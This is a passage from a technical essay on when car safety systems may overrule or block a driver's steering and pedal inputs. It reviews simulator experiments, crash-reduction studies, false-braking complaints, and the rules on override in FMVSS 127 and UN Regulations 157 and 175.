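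In the scenarios the system could handle, a vehicle was in the blind spot. In one of the others, a car approached too fast for the system to detect. In another, the system resisted or blocked a lane change because of a motorcycle, and then the vehicle ahead stopped so abruptly that braking alone would almost certainly not be enough.

| | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangers the system could handle:** side collisions | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
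| **Dangers the system could handle:** rear-end collisions | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| **Dangers beyond the system:** side collisions | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| **Dangers beyond the system:** rear-end collisions | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Hard protection did better than soft protection when the system had information about the danger, and worse when it didn't. Across all scenarios, the soft group had 39 collisions and the hard group 43. Drivers with hard protection were also slower to brake. Alzamili suggests that the automatic steering may have distracted them, since turning the wheel no longer had its usual effect.

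At these collision rates, hard protection would lead to fewer collisions overall as long as the system could handle more than two thirds of the dangers. That fraction is rough, because the counts are small and Alzamili designed the last scenario to expose the weakness of blocking. On real roads, a second danger would seldom appear just as the machine was dealing with the first.

Alzamili also publishes as Husam Muslim. *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Muslim and Itoh, reports the same experiment and two later ones. The second experiment had 40 drivers in four groups of ten, and each driver faced four dangers that an improved system could detect. Drivers with no help had collisions in 27 of 40 cases, those with soft protection in 10, and those with hard protection in none.

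The fourth group had an adaptive system. It resisted steering with 5, 7 or 9.6 newton metres when the driver could in principle see the other car, and blocked steering only when that car was in the blind spot. These drivers had 5 collisions in 40, between the results for soft and hard protection, and they trusted their system more than the drivers with hard protection did theirs.

The adaptive system's rule makes sense for an attentive driver, who may have a reason to continue despite seeing the other car. But in case A, the other car may be visible in the mirror to a driver who hasn't looked. A car that tracked the driver's gaze could block the turn if he hadn't checked the mirror, and merely resist it if he had.

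### Shared control and traded control

The Tsukuba experiments mostly tested drivers who were making a mistake, while *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the machine makes one. Meaningful human control is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it serves, and that at least one person should be responsible for what it does.

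Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36, recruited around Delft University of Technology, wore virtual-reality headsets and steered along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. They had to overtake nine vehicles while others came towards them. Each driver also made eight automated trips, and on every one the machine steered towards a motorcycle without warning. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might fail and that they would have to intervene.

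On half of the trips, driver and machine steered together through haptic shared control. On the other half they used traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time. If the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, the machine stopped steering completely. On a 38-centimetre wheel, that would take a force of about 1 newton at the rim, roughly the weight of an apple.

With shared control, drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations sooner, and their strongest push on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations weaker. The minimum time to collision with the motorcycle was 0.35 standard deviations longer. The reaction times aren't fully comparable, because the researchers timed the driver's response from opposing forces on the wheel in one mode and from the switch in authority in the other. They measured time to collision the same way in both modes, so that result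 is better evidence of a safety benefit, though the effect was smaller.

Under shared control, drivers also tended to give higher ratings for having enough control, understanding the car and working together with it. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly between the two modes. Drivers felt responsible in both, perhaps because the researchers had told them they were.

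A feeling of control can be misleading. The researchers expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but those who reacted later rated their sense of control higher, possibly because a late correction has to be larger and is therefore more noticeable. A carmaker that relied on such ratings might choose a design that feels better but leaves less time to avoid a crash.

George and colleagues also simplified the machine. It followed a recorded path and could not respond to the driver's intentions, and the drivers could not control the speed. The experiment did not include a case in which the machine detected something the driver had missed, such as a car in the blind spot. Its results therefore support making override easy when the machine is wrong, as in case B, but don't show whether shared control would stop the driver in case A.

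### Drivers who fight the machine or adapt to it

George and colleagues measured conflict between driver and machine by multiplying their torques when the two pushed in opposite directions. The more conflict there was on a trip, the less drivers agreed that the car had understood their intentions. Some said that force against their intention felt like having control taken away, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted helped. Because the machine never responded to anyone's intentions, drivers' sense of being understood must have come from how well its fixed path and forces happened to suit them.

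Drivers resist a system more when it is unfamiliar. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) had 42 people drive in a simulator once a week for four weeks, the first time without help and then with the adaptive system. During dangerous lane changes, drivers' largest steering angle averaged about 6 degrees without help and 10 degrees in their first session with the system. After training, it fell to 3 degrees and then to 2.

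Collisions fell from 77 in 168 dangerous lane changes to 26, then 8, then none. Muslim and Itoh counted a collision whenever the time to collision fell below one second, so some of the collisions they counted were near misses. Nine of the 26 happened in the blind-spot scenario, where the system blocked the steering. Muslim and Itoh suggest that blocking the steering could not prevent these nine because drivers still controlled the speed.

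Repetition probably explains part of the improvement, since the drivers met the same kinds of danger every week. No group practised without the system, so the effect of repetition can't be separated from the effect of the system. The drivers also had half an hour of training in each of the last two sessions. Someone who buys a car may get no training and go years without an intervention. For most people, a real emergency would be more like the first session with the system, when the drivers turned the wheel furthest.

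People also adapt to help they use every day. Melman and colleagues found that drivers sped up when a haptic system helped them stay in their lane, which cancelled out its safety benefit. When the researchers weakened the help above the speed limit, drivers settled around the limit.

### When the resistance stops

A driver who pushes against a stiff wheel may turn it too far when the resistance disappears. This could happen in Alzamili's soft system, which was designed to switch off the extra torque as soon as the driver overrode it. The force needed at the rim then dropped from about 50 newtons to 5 while the driver was still pushing hard. His collision counts don't separate out any crashes this may have caused.

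Full blocking has a similar problem. Suppose the driver has turned a steer-by-wire wheel 10 degrees to the left while the machine has kept the tyres straight. If the machine suddenly reconnects the two, the car will swerve left even if the driver holds the wheel still. In the four-week study, the system reduced this risk by applying force to the wheel to help the driver line it up with the tyres, and by sounding a tone three seconds before it returned control.

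Another solution is to return control gradually by raising λ in the blending formula from 0 to 1 over a second or two. Halfway through, a wheel turned 10 degrees would steer the car as if it were turned 5 degrees, so the driver would have time to feel the car drift and straighten the wheel. But a driver who needed to swerve at that moment would get only half the steering they intended, so a gradual return works better on a quiet road than in a second emergency.

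George and colleagues made the handoff gradual only when control passed to the machine. Its torque built up slowly once the driver had applied almost no force for a second. When the driver intervened, the machine released control immediately. Drivers could therefore correct its mistakes without delay, but several complained about the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers.

A barrier filter reduces its correction as the danger passes, so it often needs no separate step for returning control. But if the danger vanishes suddenly, the correction does too. If a person in front of the car steps aside while the driver still has the accelerator floored, the car surges forward unless its engineers have also limited how quickly power can return.

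## Cars on the road that already overrule drivers

Most new cars can already overrule their drivers, though usually for only a second or two. Their engineers had to decide in advance what a driver who brakes or steers badly is probably trying to do. For anti-lock brakes and stability control, they assumed the driver has the right aim but carries it out poorly. Automatic emergency braking is meant for a driver who should have braked and hasn't. Pedal-error control limits acceleration when the driver seems to have pressed the accelerator by mistake, so it treats a clear command as the opposite of what the driver meant. Emergency lane keeping and speed assistance push back but usually give way if the driver insists.

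| System | What triggers it | What it does | How the driver can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | A braked wheel is about to lock | Releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second | Only by braking more gently |
| Stability control | The car rotates faster or slower than the steering angle implies | Brakes single wheels and cuts engine power | With a switch, in many cars, until the next start |
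| Automatic emergency braking | A collision ahead is likely and the driver hasn't responded | Warns, then brakes | By steering away or flooring the accelerator |
| Pedal-error control | The driver floors the accelerator close to an obstacle, at a standstill or a crawl | Cuts power and may brake | By lifting off the pedal, or by switching the system off beforehand |
| Emergency lane keeping | The car is leaving its lane and a collision may be imminent | Steers or brakes the car back towards the lane | By steering against it |
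| Speed assistance | The car exceeds the speed limit | Warns, pushes the pedal back or reduces power | By pressing harder, or with a switch until the next start |

### Anti-lock brakes and stability control

A braked wheel turns more slowly than the car is moving. Engineers measure the difference as slip:

s = (v − ωr) / v

Here v is the car's speed, ω is the wheel's rate of rotation and r is its radius. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. On a paved road, tyres usually grip best at a slip of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and a locked front wheel can't steer the car. A frightened driver who stamps on the pedal would lock the wheels, so anti-lock brakes release some of the pressure the driver has demanded, and the car stops better as a result.

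Anti-lock brakes impose a hard limit on the driver, but drivers seldom object because the system helps them do what they are trying to do. On loose gravel or deep snow, however, anti-lock brakes may lengthen the stop, because a locked wheel digs in and can stop the car sooner.

Stability control starts from the steering wheel. Its computer calculates how fast the car ought to be rotating, as seen from above:

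r = v δ / (L + K v²)

In this formula, r is the rate of rotation, δ is the angle of the front wheels, L is the distance between the axles, and K describes how much the car tends to run wide at speed. If L is 2.7 metres and K is 0.0037 s²/m, a car at 25 m/s with its front wheels turned 2 degrees should rotate at about 10 degrees per second. If a sensor measures 18, the tail is sliding out, and the system slows the rotation by braking only the outer front wheel, which a driver can't do with a single brake pedal.

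The calculation assumes that the steering angle shows where the driver wants to go, so in case A of the motorway example, stability control would help the driver swerve into the occupied lane without skidding.

### Automatic emergency braking

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans. According to UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, the system detects a potential collision ahead, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. The driver can override it at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. The equivalent rule for lorries and buses, reproduced on EUR-Lex, allows the same override and states that false braking should not be so common that drivers switch the system off.

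At higher speeds, the car has to predict whether the driver will steer. Below about 52 km/h, on the figures used earlier, a swerve has to start before full braking does, so the system can wait to see whether the driver steers. At 100 km/h, it has to brake about 0.8 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer clear, so it will brake for some drivers who were about to steer.

### Lane keeping and speed assistance

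The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars to have emergency lane keeping and speed assistance that drivers can override. Speed assistance may warn drivers or push back through the accelerator, but must not stop them from exceeding the limit it indicates. Drivers can switch either system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. Japan has also adopted UN Regulation 178 on emergency lane keeping, according to its transport ministry.

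Both systems depend on information that is often wrong. A camera on a motorway may pick up the speed limit sign for the exit road beside it. Lane markings wear away or lead into roadworks, as they did for the driver who had to pull his car away from a concrete barrier. European rules cap the force needed to overcome emergency lane keeping at 50 newtons, about the same as the strongest resistance in the Tsukuba experiments. This lets drivers overcome the system when it is wrong, but also when they are steering towards a car they haven't seen.

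### When flooring the accelerator cancels the brakes

Suppose a driver pulls out and floors the accelerator to overtake a slow lorry. The car is briefly close behind the lorry and gaining fast, so the emergency braking system may predict a collision. Braking then could leave the car halfway into the oncoming lane. The UN rules therefore give flooring the accelerator as an example of a conscious action that overrides emergency braking.

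A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake presses it to the floor. If the car treats that as a decision to accelerate, it cancels emergency braking when the driver needs it. A driver may also press the accelerator without making any decision about the hazard ahead, as in a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida.

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012), from the US regulator NHTSA, proposed that the brake should override the accelerator when both pedals are down, for instance because the accelerator is trapped. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2019, according to GlobalSpec's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019). Such a rule helps a driver who is pressing the brake, but in a pedal misapplication the driver typically hasn't touched it, so the car receives pedal input only from the accelerator.

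### How pedal-error control recognises a mistake

Designers have mostly avoided the conflict by limiting pedal-error control to situations where hardly anyone would accelerate hard on purpose. *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置について（UN-R175 関係）* (2025), a paper by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes the test in UN Regulation 175. The car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from another car, a wall or a pedestrian target, and the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if it hits the obstacle at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have been going with nothing in the way.

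A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² covers 1.5 metres in one second and reaches 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h. A 30% cut lowers the impact speed to 7.6 km/h. A car that accelerates at 5 m/s² would reach 14 km/h over the same distance, so it must cut its speed by 43% to get under the 8 km/h cap. Either car could pass and still hit a pedestrian at jogging pace.

A later version of the rule adds a test for creeping, the slow forward roll of an automatic car when the driver releases the brake. A creeping car passes if it avoids the obstacle or has stopped accelerating by impact. GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026) dates that version to 11 January 2026 and says it also covers light goods vehicles.

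Errors can be distinguished from decisions largely because the distance is so short. A car following a curve of radius R moves sideways by about x²/(2R) over a distance x. With the wheel turned nearly as far as it will go, R might be 5 metres, and the car then moves only about 22 centimetres sideways in 1.5 metres, so the driver can't be planning to steer round the wall. A driver who does mean to accelerate hard there is probably in the wrong gear, and cutting the power is right in that case too. At 15 metres there is plenty of room to steer, so the same press is much weaker evidence of an error.

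Wrongly refusing to accelerate also does little harm at low speed, except somewhere like a level crossing. Some designs restore power after the driver has held the pedal down for several seconds, but a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will also hold it down. Lifting the foot and pressing again is better evidence of intention, because it gives someone pressing the wrong pedal a chance to notice.

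A car can also detect a pedal error from the way the driver presses the pedal. The Japanese ministry's 2020 certification terms distinguished devices that detect obstacles from devices that detect only the pedal error. Toyota's Plus Support, on sale in Japan since 2020, can limit power after an abnormally hard press even when nothing is in the way. Toyota compared pedal-error crashes with ordinary driving to exclude hard presses that are usually deliberate, such as those on a hill or with the indicator on. EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, a guide on an electric-car website, also lists the selected gear and the steering angle as signals a car can use.

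A special key activates Plus Support, so a family can give the system to the one member who needs it. The key is a crude driver model, but it avoids having to identify the driver and judge their driving from a camera. Age alone would be a poor substitute for the key. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as other drivers to press the wrong pedal. If other drivers made one such error in every million hard presses, older drivers would make eight, and nearly all of their hard presses would still be intentional.

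### Pedal errors at higher speeds

Suppose a driver at 30 km/h sees a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and floors the accelerator by mistake. Full braking would stop the car in less than 5 metres. If pressing the accelerator cancels the emergency braking and the car accelerates at 3 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. The tests in Regulation 175 don't cover this situation because the car is moving too fast.

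Pedal errors in moving cars cause crashes across a wide range of speeds, according to the Japanese ministry's plan for testing moving cars, which also suggests that their cost to society is large. Japan's safety-rating programme may start scoring cars on how they handle these errors in fiscal 2027 at the earliest. Canada examined 14 real collisions caused by pedal misapplication for a UN working group and found that only a few would have triggered a system assessed under Regulation 175, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate the share for all pedal errors, and the report doesn't describe how Canada chose them. The group planned more research in 2026 on widening the conditions in which systems intervene.

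Considering the steering together with the pedal could widen them. An overtaking driver steers out from behind the lorry. If the driver floors the accelerator and keeps heading straight at a pedestrian whom the car has clearly detected, the car has few good reasons to stop braking. A car could require some steering away from the obstacle before a floored pedal cancels the brakes. A driver who pressed the wrong pedal while swerving would still cancel them by mistake.

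Japan's first requirement, according to the ministry's 2025 summary, covers only cars at a standstill. It applies to new types of automatic passenger car from September 2028, and to imports a year later. In January 2026, the ministry adopted a stricter version, which also covers creeping cars, pedestrians and light lorries. The stricter version applies to new types from September 2030 and to existing models still in production from September 2032. The United Nations treaty record listed 59 parties to Regulation 175, but a country can be a party without making the device compulsory.

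### Crash reductions in the field

To measure what these systems do on real roads, researchers have to allow for how much people drive, which police reports don't record. A common method compares crashes that a system could prevent with crashes it should barely affect, such as being hit from behind while stationary:

reduction = 1 − (A₁/B₁) / (A₀/B₀)

A is the number of preventable crashes, B is the number of control crashes, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without stability control. If cars without it had 300 single-vehicle crashes for every 1,000 control crashes, and cars with it had 198, the reduction would be 34%.

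That was NHTSA's estimate for passenger cars when it made stability control compulsory in 2007. For sport utility vehicles, which roll over more easily, the estimate was 59%. Both came largely from comparing models after stability control became standard with earlier versions of the same models. Every buyer of the newer version got the system, so the results are less likely to be skewed by careful drivers choosing it. Other changes to the newer cars could still account for some of the difference.

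Anti-lock brakes have a weaker record. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) found that they reduced crashes of all severities by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fewer cars hit pedestrians, or other vehicles on wet roads, but more ran off the road. One possible explanation is that a car with locked wheels slides straight ahead when its driver swerves in panic, while anti-lock brakes let the car follow the driver's mistaken steering off the road.

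In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, Cicchino (2017) studied emergency braking using police reports from 22 US states between 2010 and 2014. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than the same models without them. A warning alone cut these crashes by 27%. Automatic braking therefore seems to prevent many crashes that a warning alone would not, probably because a driver who looks up late has no time to react to a warning. The systems were optional, and although Cicchino adjusted for drivers' age and sex, people who paid for them may also drive more carefully.

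In a later study, from 2022, Cicchino found that emergency braking for pedestrians reduced crashes with them by about 27% overall, but found no reduction on unlit roads at night. The average therefore overstates the benefit on dark roads, where many pedestrian deaths happen.

The best-known Japanese figures on pedal-error control come from Toyota. The company examined about 2,500 car-park accidents among some 60,000 cars in 2015 and 2016, and reported about 70% fewer pedal-error accidents in cars with its obstacle-detecting system. A reduction of that size is plausible, because the system is designed to work in car parks. But the 70% is a rough figure, because Toyota was assessing its own system and pedal errors probably caused only a small share of the 2,500 accidents. It also can't be applied to pedal errors at higher speeds.

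### False braking

Evidence of false braking comes mostly from complaints. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that they had braked for no apparent reason. That is about one complaint per 6,000 cars. If only one affected driver in 100 complained, about one car in 60 would have been affected. Nobody knows what share of affected drivers complained, and some of these cars may have braked for something the driver hadn't noticed.

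Recalls give firmer evidence, because the manufacturer has accepted that there is a defect. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an over-the-air software update that could trigger false emergency braking. Unlike a worn part, a software error like this can appear in thousands of vehicles at about the same time.

False braking is particularly dangerous in a heavy truck. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Truckers have told regulators that guardrails on a bend, or the shadow of an overpass, can set off the brakes. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway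 that made Carrie Moore's truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. Land Line belongs to a truckers' association that opposes compulsory emergency braking, so it has a reason to feature such cases. Still, they suggest that unnecessary braking can do more than slow the vehicle a little.

### Mistaken refusals that leave no record

Police and insurance records start with a crash or a claim, so they miss overrides that lead to neither. If pedal-error control cuts the power while a driver is trying to clear a junction, and the next car stops in time, the incident won't appear in either. If lane keeping pulls a driver back towards a pothole, the only evidence may be a damaged tyre.

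Even when a mistaken refusal causes a crash, the harm can be hard to see in overall statistics. A system that prevents 100 crashes and causes 10 gives the same net reduction as one that prevents 91 and causes 1. A buyer comparing average safety could be indifferent between them, but the first system harms ten times as many people whose input was right. Investigators could tell the two apart only by examining individual crashes, and they would need to know that the system had intervened.

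Cases in which a car wrongly obeyed its driver are easier to find than cases in which it wrongly refused. Many cars have a recorder that stores the last few seconds of pedal and brake data when they crash. The data may show that the driver floored the accelerator before the impact and the brakes never came on. A refusal that prevents a crash, or is mistaken but harmless, doesn't trigger the recorder, so researchers who rely on it will see far more of the cases in which the car should have refused.

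Manufacturers could correct this by recording every intervention, with a few seconds of video from before and after. Reviewers could then estimate from a random sample how many of the drivers had a good reason for what they did. They would still disagree about some clips, because a driver who was about to brake looks much like one who wasn't.

### The US emergency braking standard

The dispute over FMVSS 127, the American standard for automatic emergency braking, is now partly about how much false braking to tolerate. NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and it must detect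 pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

Most American cars already have some form of emergency braking. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters article on Boursorama, reports that 20 carmakers had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023 under a voluntary agreement. The standard would mainly force carmakers to improve these systems. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million.

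The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argues that the 62 mph requirement is practically impossible with available technology and would make cars brake unpredictably. The association has an interest in avoiding the cost, but braking distances give its objection some basis. At 62 mph, the car has to start braking while an attentive driver could still steer round the obstacle, so requiring the system to avoid every collision makes unnecessary braking more likely.

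In November 2024, NHTSA rejected most of the industry's requests for changes. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the warning signals, corrected a pedestrian test and removed some unnecessary wording. The association sued in January 2025, and the new administration froze pending rules a few days later. A notice with the same title (2025) delayed the amendment's effective date but left the 2029 deadline in place. The court suspended the case in February 2025 while the government reviewed the standard.

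On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the 2029 deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line reported the extension as settled. NHTSA proposed the delay because some cars might fail to meet the standard in time and become illegal to sell. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

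Based on NHTSA's earlier estimate, a two-year delay could lead to about 700 more deaths. That assumes carmakers could have met the standard in 2029 and would improve nothing before 2031 under the delay, so the real number is probably lower. The estimate also depends on how often the new systems would brake unnecessarily at high speed, which nobody can measure until they are on the road. According to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, the agency is inviting data on that risk and might reconsider the requirements if unexpected braking proves to be a significant danger.

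## What vehicle regulations permit during a handoff

International traffic law long assumed that a person drives the car. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and countries that join it must make their own traffic rules conform. Article 8 requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, and Article 13 requires them to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Read strictly, these duties are hard to reconcile with a car that blocks its driver's steering.

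A March 2016 amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic relaxed its rules on the driver's duties. A system that influences the driving now counts as compatible with those duties if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore doesn't guarantee every driver an override. A car can refuse a driver's input without breaching the convention if it follows a UN regulation that allows the refusal.

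Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets the requirement for a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and with domestic law on its operation. Neither amendment specifies when a machine may overrule a person. That depends on technical regulations that countries adopt under a separate 1958 agreement. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, that agreement has 62 parties, and automated cars made in one can be sold in the others without further checks.

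### How Regulation 157 treats the driver's inputs

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways and similar roads. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself if its driver fails to take over. Manufacturers must also follow any supplements adopted since then.

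According to the introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time". But paragraph 6.3.6 lets the system reduce or suppress any steering or pedal input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent collision risk. In practice paragraph 6.3.6 takes precedence, because an authority has to approve a car that meets the requirements in paragraphs 5 to 9, and the introduction isn't part of those paragraphs.

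In this regulation, an override is an input that takes priority while the system is still active. Deactivation switches the system off, and some inputs both override the system and deactivate it.

| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Steers with more than a threshold force and duration | The input overrides the automatic steering and, if the driver is holding the wheel, switches the system off |
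| Brakes harder than the system | The input overrides the automatic speed control and starts a takeover request, or switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Brakes more gently than the system | The system's braking continues, but a deliberate press starts a takeover request |
| Accelerates | The input may override the speed control, but only as far as the regulation's other requirements allow |
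| Switches on the indicator | The system starts a takeover request |
| Steers, brakes or accelerates in a way that the system detects is creating an imminent collision risk | The system may reduce or suppress the input |

The steering threshold exists to prevent accidental overrides, such as when a startled driver grips the wheel. The regulation requires it to vary with the driver's attentiveness, among other things, but gives no figures and doesn't specify whether attentiveness should raise or lower it. Presumably an attentive driver should need less force. The duration of the input matters as much as the force, because if the driver had to hold it for 0.3 seconds at 120 km/h, the car would travel 10 metres before it responded.

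The different treatment of the pedals fits the harm a mistaken press of each can do. A driver who brakes unnecessarily usually does little harm, so harder braking prevails. Pressing the accelerator can't make an active system follow too closely or exceed 130 km/h. This protects a driver who stamps on the wrong pedal with both hands off the wheel, because the system keeps steering and stays within its limits. With a hand on the wheel, the same press can switch the system off, and its limits no longer apply. In that case, the car has to either act under paragraph 6.3.6 before the system switches off or rely on its separate emergency systems, which must stay on.

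The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one where braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the collision. For the car approaching a stationary obstacle at 25 m/s, the risk becomes imminent at a distance of 25²/(2 × 5), or about 63 metres. Full braking could still prevent the collision until the car is 39 metres away. A manufacturer can therefore have the car ignore the accelerator well before full braking becomes necessary, or wait longer and give the driver more time to correct the input.

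### Tests of the driver, and the ten seconds

While the system is driving, Regulation 157 requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two different signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a conscious head movement or an input to the controls. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt.

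This standard is low, and has to be, because the system allows the driver to stop watching the road. A driver who fell asleep immediately after giving the last sign of availability could travel for 45 seconds, or 1.5 kilometres at 120 km/h, before the takeover request began.

Once the driver acts, it matters whether they pass the test of attentiveness. They pass if the car confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, that they are looking at the rear-view mirrors, or that their head movement is directed mainly at the driving task. The manufacturer decides how the car confirms this and must support its choice with evidence.

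For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it could stop before the exit if the driver didn't respond. For an unexpected event, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request must become more insistent within four seconds and, if the car is moving, include a warning the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request started. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

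At 120 km/h, the car covers 333 metres in those ten seconds. In a minimum risk manoeuvre it normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s², which takes another 139 metres. It therefore needs about 470 metres to stop from the start of the takeover request. An obstacle will often be closer than that when the car detects it.

The regulation deals with nearer obstacles by requiring the system to keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane by itself, at any speed at which it operates. This makes the driver's reaction time less critical than in Gold's experiment, where drivers had five or seven seconds to avoid a wreck. But the driver is also more likely to act while the car is carrying out its own emergency manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, a stationary obstacle becomes an imminent collision risk 111 metres away. With five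 seconds' warning, the car would reach that point after 1.7 seconds and have to brake hard. Gold's drivers first steered after 2.27 seconds on average.

### Switching the system off in an emergency

Under paragraph 5.3.3, these emergency manoeuvres may end only when the collision risk has gone or the driver has deactivated the system. Paragraph 6.2.5.3 allows the system to delay that deactivation until the risk has gone. A manufacturer that uses the full delay can therefore stop a driver who grabs the wheel from ending the manoeuvre.

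The driver may still be able to steer if deactivation is delayed. A driver can override an active system, so a strong enough turn of the wheel should take priority over the automatic steering while the car continues to brake. On this reading, when the driver swerves 30 metres from an obstacle at 25 m/s, the car swerves and brakes at the same time, and the tyre grip assumed earlier is just enough for both.

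Paragraph 6.3.6 wouldn't allow the car to block this swerve if the next lane were clear, because the risk of hitting the obstacle already existed and wasn't "due to this driver input". A system that tested only whether braking could prevent a crash might still block the swerve by mistake.

### The two motorway cases under Regulation 157

If the automated system is still active in case A, paragraph 6.3.6 clearly allows it to block the turn into the occupied lane but doesn't require it to, because the wording is "may". Once the system allows the turn and switches off, it no longer has a duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, since that duty applies only to an active system.

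A few tenths of a second could determine whether the system is still active. During a takeover request, it may switch off as soon as the driver takes hold of the wheel in response and passes the attentiveness test. The driver in case A has looked up from a phone and is staring at the road ahead, which is enough to pass, although he hasn't checked the mirror. If the system switches off when he grips the wheel and he swerves half a second later, paragraph 6.3.6 no longer applies, and only the car's other emergency systems can resist him. The regulation requires the car to suspend entertainment on its built-in displays when it issues the request, but this doesn't affect a phone.

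In case B, where the machine has missed the tyre, the regulation favours the driver. The system may suppress an input only if it has detected a collision risk that the input creates, and steering into an empty lane creates none. It can't refuse the swerve just because it hasn't detected a reason for it. The driver still has to exceed the steering threshold, though, and a high threshold could delay the swerve too long.

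The permission also depends on what the system has detected, which may be wrong. If a faulty sensor falsely detected another car in the empty lane, the system could block the swerve in case B and still comply with the wording of paragraph 6.3.6. In the case with both a tyre and a second car, the system could block the swerve because of the car. The rules on override don't require it to treat the swerve as a reason to brake for something it hasn't detected.

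Case A would be harder to judge if the other car were further back. When the system changes lanes by itself on an ordinary trip, it must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s², and it must leave a gap of at least one second. If the automated car is doing 120 km/h and the other 150, these rules require a gap of about 48 metres at the start of the manoeuvre, assuming the approaching vehicle begins to brake 0.4 seconds later. A driver who swerved into a 40-metre gap would break that standard, but the other car could still slow down in time. This wouldn't count as an imminent collision, so the system would have to allow the driver a lane change that it may not make itself.

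### The UK's proposal to replace "override"

On 18 May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction to Regulation 157 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). The sentence would then read that the driver can always deactivate the system. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as under formal review, with no decision.

The change would remove the open conflict with paragraph 6.3.6, which limits overrides. But the new sentence would conflict with paragraph 6.2.5.3, which lets the system delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. The system may also handle deactivation differently after a severe failure. An accurate introduction would have to mention both exceptions. Since the proposal wouldn't change the word in the override rules, it would probably make little difference to how cars behave.

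The proposal's reporting requirement could matter more. Manufacturers would have to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, and the authority would have to upload the information to a shared database within 14 days. Regulators in other countries could then learn sooner that a system was wrongly refusing drivers, if such refusals counted as critical incidents.

### Regulation 171 keeps the driver responsible

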